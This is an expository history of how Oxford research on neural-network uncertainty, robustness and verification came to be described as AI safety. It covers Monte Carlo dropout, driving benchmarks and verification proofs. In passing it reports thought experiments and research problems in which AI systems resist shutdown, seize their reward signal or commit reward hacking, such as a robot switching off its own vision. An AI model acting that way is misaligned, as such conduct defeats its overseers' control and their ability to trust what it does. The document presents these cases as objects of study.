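# How Oxford uncertainty and robustness researchers came to describe their work as AI safety

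## What "AI safety" meant in 2016 and which Oxford groups are concerned

AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. In 2016 several groups at the University of Oxford worked on closely related problems, including how to estimate the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions, keep a vision system working when the images change, and prove that a system behaves as its designers intend. Researchers usually called this work machine learning, computer vision or formal verification. Ten years later the Torr Vision Group, which began in computer vision, lists AI safety as one of its two main subjects, while other Oxford groups describe their safety work more broadly.

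In 2016 some people used "AI safety" to mean making machines reliable in risky jobs, and others used it to mean preventing a catastrophe from very capable AI. Oxford had people in both groups, mostly in different departments.

### Uncertainty, robustness and verification

Yarin Gal, one of the Oxford researchers, wrote his doctoral thesis at Cambridge in 2016. Its opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, describes a website that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. The site's neural network has learned only from pictures of dogs, and a visitor uploads a picture of a cat. An ordinary network still picks a breed, perhaps with high confidence, because picking a breed is all it can do. Gal wants the answer to come with a warning that the photograph lies outside the training data. Bayesian deep learning, his field, supplies such warnings by making a network give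 a probability distribution over its answers instead of a single answer.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The network has never been shown a cat, and training it on pictures of cats would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If owners mislabelled some of their dogs, adding more photographs with equally unreliable labels would not help. People often call the two kinds "reducible" and "irreducible", but Gal avoids those words because more precise measurement can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. The cat is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

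Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change, by accident or by attack. A robust image model still recognises a beagle when the photograph is dim, or when someone has altered a few pixels to make the model answer "poodle". An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong.

Testing a network on a thousand altered pictures doesn't show how it will classify the next one. Verification mathematically proves that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. If *x* is the beagle photograph and *f* the network, the property might be that *f*(*x′*) = "beagle" for every picture *x′* whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount ε. The proof covers only those pictures, so it doesn't help with the cat.

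### Reliability and catastrophe

The catastrophe meaning of "AI safety" was in use by January 2015, when the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), an institute at Cambridge, announced that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists as safety researchers Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies very advanced AI. It lists computer science professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, separately.

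Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retell an example of Bostrom's that shows most clearly what those safety researchers feared. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system then has a reason to turn the Earth into a factory, because more material means more paperclips, and a reason to stop people from interfering. The example rests on two general claims, that a machine can be highly intelligent and still have a trivial goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Burden and colleagues call the field AI existential safety, the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. They say the work was largely theoretical until about 2014.

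Gal used "AI safety" to refer to much more immediate risks. In his thesis, the "umbrella field of AI safety" includes automated diagnosis, drones and self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and the control of critical systems. The danger is that a model maps an input to the wrong output when a life depends on it. One of his examples is a fatal crash in which part of an assisted driving system failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. If that component had reported its uncertainty, the system could have alerted the driver to take the wheel.

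He knew that this was an unusual use of the term, and called his interpretation "rather different" from others in the field. The contrast he drew was not with Bostrom, though. It was with research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may find ways to cheat. (The online copy of the chapter cites a crash report from 2017, so Gal revised it after 2016. But his post on the thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, lists the discussion of AI safety among its new parts, so the discussion itself is probably original.)

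Relations between the two camps were uneasy. In *Transcript*, the text of a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers were "very adamant that talks should only be about short-term AI issues". Conn had a stake in this, as an employee of FLI, a US nonprofit that has funded AI safety research since 2015 and cared a good deal about long-term issues. But the account is consistent with the effort writers of the time made to find common ground.

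### Two texts that joined the meanings

FLI's attempt came first. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, gives examples of the research that the open letter of January 2015 called for. Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at FHI. The article uses the same four headings for computer science twice, once for near-term systems and once for machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks.

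| Heading | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Self-driving cars with provable properties | Systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
| Validity | Do those requirements rule out unwanted behaviour? | A robot vacuum that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | Capable agents that seize control of their own reward signal |
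| Security | Can outsiders manipulate the system? | Cyber-attacks on AI in critical roles | "Containers" for systems that may misbehave |
| Control | Can people correct the system once it is running? | Handover between automated and human driving | Systems that do not resist being switched off |

The repetition matters more than the headings because it meant that somebody who proved theorems about aircraft software and somebody who worried about superintelligence could both point to "verification" and mean related things. Russell and colleagues also explain how a proven system can still go wrong. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ". φ may be false in the real world, as when a cat turns up on a site for dogs. ψ may also be the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum that satisfies its requirement by dumping its dirt and collecting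 it again. Uncertainty researchers had tools for the first problem, while the second was closer to Bostrom's worry about paperclips.

The prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, include Maike Osborne, an Oxford machine learning researcher; Michael Wooldridge, then head of Oxford's Department of Computer Science; and Bostrom and four FHI colleagues. Their signatures are weak evidence of a shared field, because more than 8,000 people signed and the letter calls for AI that is "robust and beneficial" without using the word "safety".

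The word is in the title of the other founding text. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Chris Olah explained the motive in the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016): most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. So the paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and superintelligence appears in it mainly as something one need not invoke. Amodei and colleagues describe five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

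- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback which stray objects to throw out and which to keep.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
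- Distribution shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Uncertainty researchers could immediately describe their work on distribution shift as AI safety. Amodei and colleagues want a model to often perform well on data from a different distribution than its training data, and to detect when it is performing badly. The second goal is very nearly the purpose of Bayesian deep learning. As a trial project, they propose a speech recogniser whose stated confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, where the systems of 2016 tended to make errors with high confidence. Uncertainty research was also partly relevant to safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues cite Gal's work with his supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani, as a way to estimate uncertainty, which designers could use to build agents that avoid rare disasters. Side effects and reward hacking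 were much newer topics, with little earlier research.

Only part of robustness research fit the five problems listed by Amodei and colleagues. Accidental changes to the input fall under distribution shift, but they put deliberate attacks under "security", one of several related problems outside the five. Verification researchers had a weaker claim, because Amodei and colleagues call formal verification "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. Gal thought much the same in his thesis, where he offers uncertainty estimates as a substitute for the proofs that learned systems do not allow. Verification researchers had a better claim under FLI's list, which begins with verification. That list also includes security, though Russell and colleagues had in mind software bugs and network intrusions more than deliberately altered images.

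Both lists are still in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces the subject through the five problems, then notes that later surveys add monitoring and systemic effects. The Future of Life Institute still describes the technical side of safety research as verification, validity, security and control on its *Our people* page.

### The Oxford groups

Gal leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in the Department of Computer Science. He came from Cambridge, where he and Ghahramani wrote *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), which showed how to get uncertainty estimates from dropout, a training technique already in wide use. OATML did not exist in 2016. Gal announced it on his University of Oxford page on 30 October 2018 as "a general ML research group".

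Philip Torr leads the Torr Vision Group (TVG) in the Department of Engineering Science. He took his doctorate at Oxford, spent six years at Microsoft Research and then taught at Oxford Brookes University, according to the University of Oxford's *Philip Torr* profile. The group dates from 2005, moved to Oxford in 2013 and has 25 to 30 members, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page. It mainly worked on teaching computers to recognise, outline and track objects. In 2021, Torr won a national fellowship on resistance to adversarial interference.

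Marta Kwiatkowska, in Computer Science, has a background in formal verification. Her best-known work is PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a stated requirement.

Alessandro Abate, in the same department, works on verification and control, especially for systems that interact with the physical world. In 2024, he and Gal co-wrote a paper with others on choosing which human preferences to collect for training language models. The paper appears on OATML's *Yarin Gal* page.

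Osborne works on Bayesian machine learning in Engineering Science. Osborne's best-known result outside the field is a 2013 estimate, made with Frey, of how many jobs computers could take over. Both founding texts cite it, and Russell and colleagues also thank Osborne for comments on their draft. By 2020 Osborne was writing papers with Gal and his students.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute within the Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. Amodei and colleagues classed it as part of the "futurist community" and remarked that such groups had not focused much on modern machine learning. After the institute closed, its staff compiled a list that includes, under "AI Safety", a 2012 paper on confining an AI to answering questions and a 2016 paper on agents that people can safely interrupt. They may not have used that term for the work at the time.

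### Dated evidence and four proposed causes

The same caution applies to every group. Showing that a group changed how it described itself requires at least two texts of known date written by the group, such as web pages, papers, grant summaries or job adverts.

Web pages are the most direct of these and the easiest to misread. Gal's personal page has news from 2018 next to a job title at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which did not exist until 2023, so the page alone doesn't show when "AI safety" was added to its list of applications. Dated copies are more useful for this. A copy of OATML's *Yarin Gal* biography whose latest news is from November 2021 has "AI safety" in that list, and the current version has "technical AI safety". A group's description of its work can also stay the same while the work changes. OATML described its research in the same sentence in December 2021 and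 in October 2026, but the lists of recent papers below it were quite different.

Members' descriptions of their work need to be considered separately from their group's. Around 2021 Sebastian Farquhar, then a postdoc with Gal, listed medium- and long-term AI safety as an interest on OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar* page, when the group's homepage did not mention safety in describing its research. Papers are reliably dated but show only how their co-authors described the work. Grant summaries are also dated, but applicants write them to please a funder. A job advert is harder to dismiss as mere presentation because it comes with a salary. Torr Vision Group's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning* advert is for someone to advance the "interpretability, safety, and alignment" of machine learning systems, but the online copy is undated, so it cannot help establish when the change happened.

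There are four candidate causes of the new wording. One is closeness to FHI, whose staff worked on catastrophic risk in the same city. Another is philanthropic money from FLI and from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The others are the arrival of language models and demand from government, especially from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. If FHI had an influence, there should be shared people and joint papers before 2024. If money did, there should be grants that predate the new wording. The effects of language models and government demand are harder to tell apart by date, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the taskforce followed within a year, so it is also necessary to look at who paid for the work and which systems the researchers studied.

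## 2015 to 2021: uncertainty estimates for cars and medicine

OATML's early research grew out of Monte Carlo dropout, a way to get uncertainty estimates from an ordinary neural network with little extra computation. Gal and Ghahramani released their paper on it in June 2015 and presented it at a conference in 2016. Over the next five years, Gal, his students and other researchers used such estimates for self-driving cars, medical images and surveys of galaxies. Gal's group mostly called this work Bayesian deep learning. Its members often said the aim was safe AI, but they seldom used the phrase "AI safety".

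### How Monte Carlo dropout works

A network that classifies pictures gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Gal and Ghahramani explain why it is a mistake to read the top score as the network's confidence, as people often do. The network has learned a single function from its training data, and far from that data the function can take extreme values, which push the top score close to 1 without justification. The dog website in Gal's thesis, for example, could give a picture of a cat a score of 0.99 for "beagle".

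Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. For each training example, it switches off some of the network's units at random, each with a fixed probability, so that no unit can depend too much on any other. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and use the whole network, with its weights scaled down to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same photograph through the network *T* times, with different units switched off each time. The spread of the *T* answers measures the network's uncertainty.

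The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian does not settle on one set of weights *ω*, but keeps a probability distribution over all the sets of weights that might explain the training data (*X*, *Y*), and averages their predictions:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *X*, *Y*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *ω*) *p*(*ω* | *X*, *Y*) d*ω*

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The usual workaround, variational inference, is to choose a simpler family of distributions and find the member *q*(*ω*) closest to the true distribution, *p*(*ω* | *X*, *Y*). Gal and Ghahramani used the family produced by taking a fixed matrix of weights for each layer and setting random columns to zero. Drawing weights from this *q* is identical to performing dropout, as they point out in a companion paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*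 (2015).

They then wrote out the quantity to minimise to bring *q* close to the true distribution. It combines the network's error on the training data, with random units missing, and a penalty on large weights. Engineers who train with dropout and weight decay, a standard form of this penalty, already minimise the same quantity, up to constants. On this view, many existing networks were already Bayesian approximations, but their owners had not been using the uncertainty information.

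For a network that predicts a number, the estimates are:

mean ≈ (1/*T*) Σ *ŷ*ₜ

variance ≈ *τ*⁻¹ + (1/*T*) Σ *ŷ*ₜ² − mean²

Here *ŷ*ₜ is the model's output on pass *t*, and *τ*⁻¹ is the variance assumed to come from noise in the data. The rest of the variance comes from differences between the outputs. Ten passes give a reasonable estimate, although Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 for their graphs.

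The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question is entropy. If the network gives "yes" a probability *p*, the entropy is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when the answer is certain. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average answer over all the passes. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes, so it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between passes.

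Suppose a model is judging whether a photograph shows a beagle, and every pass gives a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each pass also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose that half of the passes give 0.01 and the other half 0.99. The average and the predictive entropy are unchanged, but each pass gives a nearly certain answer and has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

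A blurred photograph might produce the first result, because every version of the network finds it ambiguous. A photograph of a cat might produce the second, because nothing in training settled what the network should do with cats. Researchers came to treat the average entropy of the passes as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. (Gal's group later adapted entropy to the meanings of language models' answers, under the name semantic entropy.)

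Gal and Ghahramani's own tests were small. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and used them to extend the series. None of the networks predicted the yearly cycle. At a point far from the data, the ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted senseless values, but the ordinary network did so with high confidence and Monte Carlo dropout gave wide error bars. With one common type of unit in the network, those error bars kept widening farther from the data, while with another they levelled off.

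In a second test they gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. The network classified the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s, but around the change its outputs varied so much between passes that it would have been sensible to ask a person. On ten standard datasets, dropout also assigned higher probability to the correct held-out answers than two specialised Bayesian methods.

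### Clinics and cars

Medicine offered the simplest use for these estimates, because a doctor can take over when the network's prediction is uncertain. German researchers tried this with photographs of the retina, which show damage from diabetes. They sent specialists only the patients whose predictions were uncertain, and diagnosis became faster, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s 2019 profile of OATML's leader. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), a summary on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, concludes that dropout uncertainty works in complex diagnosis models too. In 2019 and 2020 OATML helped run a contest on estimating uncertainty in the outlines of brain tumours.

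Driving is harder, because recognising an object is only the first step and there may be nobody ready to take over. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) described a car's software as a pipeline. A perception component identifies what is on the road, a prediction component predicts where it will go, and a decision component steers and brakes. If an early component makes a mistake, the later ones use it as fact. The paper gave this explanation for the fatal trailer crash from Gal's thesis, in which the planning software acted on the perception component's mistake.

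Their main example is a hypothetical crossroads where an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of a self-driving car. The self-driving car detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. In an ordinary pipeline, the perception component outputs a car that is going straight on, so the prediction component receives no sign of a turn. In a Bayesian pipeline, the perception component may make the same mistake, but it also passes on some probability that the indicator is flashing. The prediction component uses this to calculate a probability that the other car will block the road, and the decision component slows the self-driving car in time.

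McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to accept and produce probabilities, because components that each pass their own tests can still cause a disaster when combined. They did not build such a system. They knew of no research on predicting the movement of other road users from uncertain inputs, and they doubted that a car could pass many samples from one component to the next fast enough. They also worried about how to score the whole system, since a car that tried only to minimise its chance of a collision would never move.

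*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister et al., 2017) plainly echoes the title of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) but draws little from it. McAllister and colleagues cite the earlier paper once, for the point that metrics are hard to specify without unintended consequences. They use "safety" to mean "reliably performing to a safe standard", and discuss it alongside passengers' trust and compliance with traffic law.

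All seven researchers gave Cambridge's Department of Engineering as their address, and two of them, Gal and Adrian Weller, also listed the Alan Turing Institute in London. Gal's thesis, Monte Carlo dropout and this paper all came from Cambridge, so he brought his interest in safety with him to Oxford. This weakens the theory that closeness to FHI changed how Oxford researchers thought. Cambridge had its own institutes concerned with the future of AI, and Weller thanked one of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for funding, but that is little evidence of Oxford's influence.

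Three years later Gal's Oxford group tested some of these ideas in a simulator, working with researchers at Berkeley, where McAllister had moved. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network scores a possible route by how likely the expert would be to take it, and the variance of the scores serves as a warning that the scene is unfamiliar. The car can then choose the route with the highest average score or the route whose lowest score is highest. The second rule is more pessimistic, because a low score from one network can rule out a route that the others score highly.

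Filos and colleagues called the method robust imitative planning. They tested it on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built on the driving simulator CARLA. The cars learned from demonstrations in one simulated town and then had to drive on roads unlike any in it. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
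| Learning by cheating | 0.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Robust imitative planning, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Robust imitative planning, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Two of the older methods, learning by cheating and the deep imitative model, had scored almost 100% on an earlier challenge, in which cars trained in one town and drove in a similar one, so the benchmark exposed a weakness that researchers had missed. The new method was better at reaching the destination, but not always at following the rules on the way. On unusual turns, the averaging version committed about 40% more infractions per kilometre than the deep imitative model, although the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. On roundabouts, even the best method failed 58% of the time.

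Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crash scenes for each method they compared and examined the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. Disagreement between networks helped predict crashes, but the deep imitative model's own score did not. In a further version, the car requested help from an expert when its uncertainty passed a threshold, and learned from the response. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a human driver, is always ready to respond. The car was also liable to forget what it had learned earlier.

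A British doctoral training centre, American military research bodies, Microsoft and Intel funded the research. None of the money came from funders of work on catastrophic risk.

### Objections to dropout, and the replies

In their main experiments, Filos and colleagues used an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, and tried dropout as an alternative. In 2017 McAllister and Gal had been wary of ensembles, whose uncertainties they thought could not necessarily be combined in a meaningful way. By 2020 both were willing to treat an ensemble as a simple approximation to Bayesian inference, and dropout had attracted a good deal of criticism.

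Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts. A fixed dropout rate switches off the same share of units however many examples the network has seen, so the spread of the answers partly reflects a setting an engineer chose. Gal, Hron and Kendall, in *Concrete Dropout* (2017), accepted that good estimates required a search for the right rate, which takes too much computation for large models and is impossible in reinforcement learning. They replaced the on-or-off choice with a continuous one so that the network could learn its own rate in training.

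Researchers still disagreed about which uncertainty methods suited reinforcement learning. Gal and Ghahramani had reported that a simulated agent using dropout to decide when to explore reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the usual method. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer replied in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequences of decisions. They preferred an ensemble in which each network has a fixed random component, so that the networks' predictions differ where there is no data.

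Others doubted that the method is Bayesian at all. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues worked on medical imaging, where dropout was popular as a "free lunch". In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), they tried it on a model with ten weights, each either on or off, so dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. The true function was not among them and therefore had a probability of zero under dropout. Dropout's distribution also has many peaks even when the correct one has a single peak, and they concluded that these peaks come from the method rather than the data.

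Gal's group had already conceded part of this in April 2020, when Sebastian Farquhar, Maike Osborne and Gal wrote on the OATML blog that most methods that work on large networks put all their probability on separate points, which is unsuitable for updating beliefs on new data. They proposed a smoother alternative. A probability of zero for the exact truth is also less damaging than it sounds if some of the 1,024 functions come close to it. For a car or a clinic, it matters more whether the error bars widen where the network has had little training data.

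Dropout's error bars may not widen where a model has no data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained models on points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's error bars stayed about the same width everywhere. Gal and Ghahramani saw the opposite with carbon dioxide data, but their networks were much larger, with four or five layers of 1,024 units rather than two layers of 32. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method would take more experiments. They could repair the error bars by combining dropout networks that had started from different random weights. This creates an ensemble, which removes much of the reason for using dropout, since it was meant to avoid training more than one network.

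In a 2018 workshop paper, Jishnu Mukhoti, Pontus Stenetorp and Gal replied that a flaw in how researchers compared Bayesian methods made the comparisons unfair, and they called for identical experimental set-ups. This is a reasonable answer to papers in which a newer method narrowly beats dropout, but it doesn't explain flat error bars.

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) estimates that repeated passes also multiply the computation by 20 to 100. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the passes can run at the same time, but that requires spare hardware, which a hospital is more likely to have than a car. The 2021 paper is subtitled *A Survey of Practical Methods for AI Safety*, so by then people outside Oxford were classing dropout uncertainty as AI safety.

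The most fundamental criticism came from within OATML, which Freddie Bickford Smith joined as a doctoral student in 2020. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities, and traces part of the confusion to Gal's thesis and his 2017 work with Alex Kendall. The uncertainty that more data could remove is how far entropy would fall with unlimited data, and mutual information is only the model's estimate of that fall.

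In the beagle example, a network whose passes split between 0.01 and 0.99 has an estimated 0.92 bits of removable uncertainty, because its predictions imply that more data would settle the question. But suppose that owners of dogs like this one call them beagles exactly half the time. More data would then bring every pass to 0.5 and leave the full bit of entropy, so the estimate was 0.92 bits too high. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in models simple enough for exact calculation, and found that they can be large when data are scarce, which is when people most want to know what the model has yet to learn.

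Mutual information still works better than predictive entropy for choosing which examples to label next. They suggest that this is because it tracks what the model will learn from the next example better than what it will learn in the long run. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss from the best available action. Squared error loss gives the variance, and a logarithmic penalty on probabilities gives the entropy.

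They also warn that uncertainty alone "is not a reliable indicator" of whether to trust a model. This weakens Gal's 2016 argument about safety, which relied on a car calling for its driver when its uncertainty was high. The debate over definitions continues, and another contribution, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, appeared in June 2026.

### The Turing fellowship and the Shifts challenge

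In June 2019 members of OATML announced a set of benchmarks for comparing Bayesian deep learning methods. They argued that researchers needed realistic tasks that did not require expertise in fields such as medicine. That October the Alan Turing Institute made Gal one of its first five Turing AI Fellows, with a five-year fellowship to work on "democratising safe and robust AI". According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*, he planned to turn real industrial problems into public challenges, so that competitors would produce tools for companies to use responsibly. The project's full title, given in the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, ends with "public challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning".

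The fellowship is the clearest early case of public money for Oxford work with "safe" in its description, and it came four years before Gal took a research post in government. But the £46 million programme was part of an industrial policy to keep talented researchers in Britain and connect them with companies, and the ministers quoted in the announcement talked about productivity and skills. The work had also begun before the fellowship, as Gal had written about AI safety three years before the award and the benchmarks came out four months before it.

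The Shifts challenge of August 2021 was the kind of contest that the fellowship proposed. Neil Band, Andrey Malinin, Panagiotis Tigas and Gal introduced it on OATML's blog as a test of robustness and uncertainty, to run at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Its three tasks were forecasting the weather, translating text and predicting the movement of vehicles. The data came from working services where conditions had really changed, unlike the invented roads in CARNOVEL. The vehicle data were the largest collection of their kind to date, and the four organisers expected Shifts to become the standard test in the field.

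### What the group called its work

Every item on OATML's news page has a date, which makes the page better evidence than most web pages. The table lists some of these items alongside the launch notice on Gal's site and the blog post about Shifts.

| Date | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Launch of the group | "a general ML research group" |
| April 2019 | Gal's talk at a United Nations summit | "AI which we can trust" |
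| October 2019 | Turing AI Fellowship | "safe and robust AI" |
| September 2020 | Gal's keynote at a medical imaging workshop | "safe and interpretable AI" |
| November 2020 | Workshop with Google Research | "reliable machine learning" |
| March 2021 | Papers for non-experts | "AI safety" |
| August 2021 | Shifts challenge | "robustness and uncertainty quantification" |

Of the several dozen news items from October 2018 to November 2021, only the one from March 2021 contains the phrase "AI safety". It is about three papers by Tim Rudner, a doctoral student in the group, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. One paper is on robustness, one is on interpretability, and the third is an overview that divides AI safety into robustness, assurance (whether people can understand and monitor a system) and specification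 (whether the system has the right goal). OATML routinely worked on robustness, while specification was closer to the reward hacking described by Amodei and colleagues.

The wording of these papers was probably chosen for their policy readers, who could see why safety mattered but had little use for the name of a statistical method. In December 2020 OATML announced two talks by Rudner on the same day: a lecture on Bayesian deep learning for students at University College London, and a non-technical guide to machine learning for CSET.

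Gal used the phrase "AI safety" more freely. It appears in his thesis, and in 2017 he told audiences that uncertainty had uses in interpretability and AI safety. His University of Oxford page lists AI safety first among applications, ahead of computer vision and medical analysis. That list is undated, so the earliest firm date for this ordering remains November 2021, from a copy of his OATML biography, though he may have adopted it years earlier.

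People who worried about superintelligence seem to have taken little notice of this work at first. In September 2017 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many of them wrote, shared the thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and said its first chapter discussed "practical near term AI safety". The only comment pointed out that the link was missing. Closer contacts came later, including a 2019 project by Zac Kenton, Angelos Filos and Gal on dangerous mistakes in reinforcement learning, and Open Philanthropy fellowships for two students.

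Most of the group's best-known results were on other subjects. In December 2020 *Science* published a study estimating how well government measures had slowed Covid-19, led by two OATML students, Sören Mindermann and Jan Brauner, with Mrinank Sharma of the Department of Statistics. They later advised the Cabinet Office on masks. In June 2021 a flood-detection model that Gal and his student Lewis Smith had helped to develop went into space. In November *Nature* published the group's work with Harvard, which used the evolutionary history of proteins to predict which genetic variants cause disease. Gal also worked with Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers classify galaxies, so that they would need to label only the galaxies a network could not classify confidently.

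Researchers often used the same tools for safety and for other work. A network can use its uncertainty estimates in much the same way to choose which galaxy to ask a person about and to decide when to refer a case to a doctor, but only the second use sounds like safety. "A general ML research group" was therefore an accurate description, and a researcher could call part of the work AI safety without changing it.

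In June 2021, as large models trained on text and images from the web were beginning to appear, Gal wrote a post for OATML called *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with words. Gal worried that the robustness of such models depends closely on how their training data was chosen, which could make them harmful in other uses.

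## 2017 to 2021: verification and robustness of neural networks

While Yarin Gal's group estimated how uncertain a network was, two other Oxford groups tried to prove that its answer would not change. Marta Kwiatkowska's group came to the problem from formal verification, and Philip Torr's came from computer vision. Both groups wrote about safety, mostly in the engineering sense that a component of a car or aircraft must do what its specification requires.

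### What a proof has to show

For the beagle photograph *x*, a proof has to cover every picture *x′* within ε of it. If *s* is the network's score for a breed, the proof must show that

*s*(beagle, *x′*) − *s*(*k*, *x′*) > 0

for every such *x′* and every other breed *k*. This amounts to finding the lowest value that the left-hand side can reach. If that value is positive, no picture in the set changes the label. If it is negative, the picture that produces it is an adversarial example.

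There are too many pictures to check one at a time. A small image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay as it is or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴. The methods engineers use to train networks are good at finding low values but cannot show that no lower value exists. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

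The difficulty comes from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Many networks alternate between these and linear steps (multiplying and adding). If someone knew in advance which ReLUs would output zero, the network would be linear over those inputs, and linear programming, a standard technique, would find the lowest value quickly. But *n* undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a small network with 300 of them. Katz and others proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

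Early verification tools could handle only tiny networks. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), one leading technique had until recently handled fewer than ten neurons, while practical use would require thousands or more.

### Searching layer by layer

Kwiatkowska's group looked for adversarial examples directly, but aimed to search so thoroughly that finding none would count as a proof. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) call a network's label for a picture safe if the label stays the same throughout a region around that picture. The user chooses the region, which should be small enough that a person would give every picture in it the same label. The user also chooses a family of "manipulations", the small steps the search takes through the region.

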